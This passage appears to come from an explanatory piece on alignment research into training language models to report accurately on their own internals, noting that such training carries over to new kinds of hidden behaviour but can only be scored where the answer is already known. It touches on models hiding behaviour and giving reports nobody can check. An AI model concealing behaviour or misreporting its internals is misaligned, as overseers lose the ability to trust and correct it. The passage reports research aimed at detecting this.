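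In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Experiments since then have shown that training models to report accurately can carry over to new characters, new features and new kinds of hidden behaviour. In all of these experiments, the researchers could score the reports only because they already knew the right answer or could measure it. Atkinson and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that an internal measure can be validated only in such a setting, and that it is still unknown whether their own measure would work on complex reports that nobody can verify.
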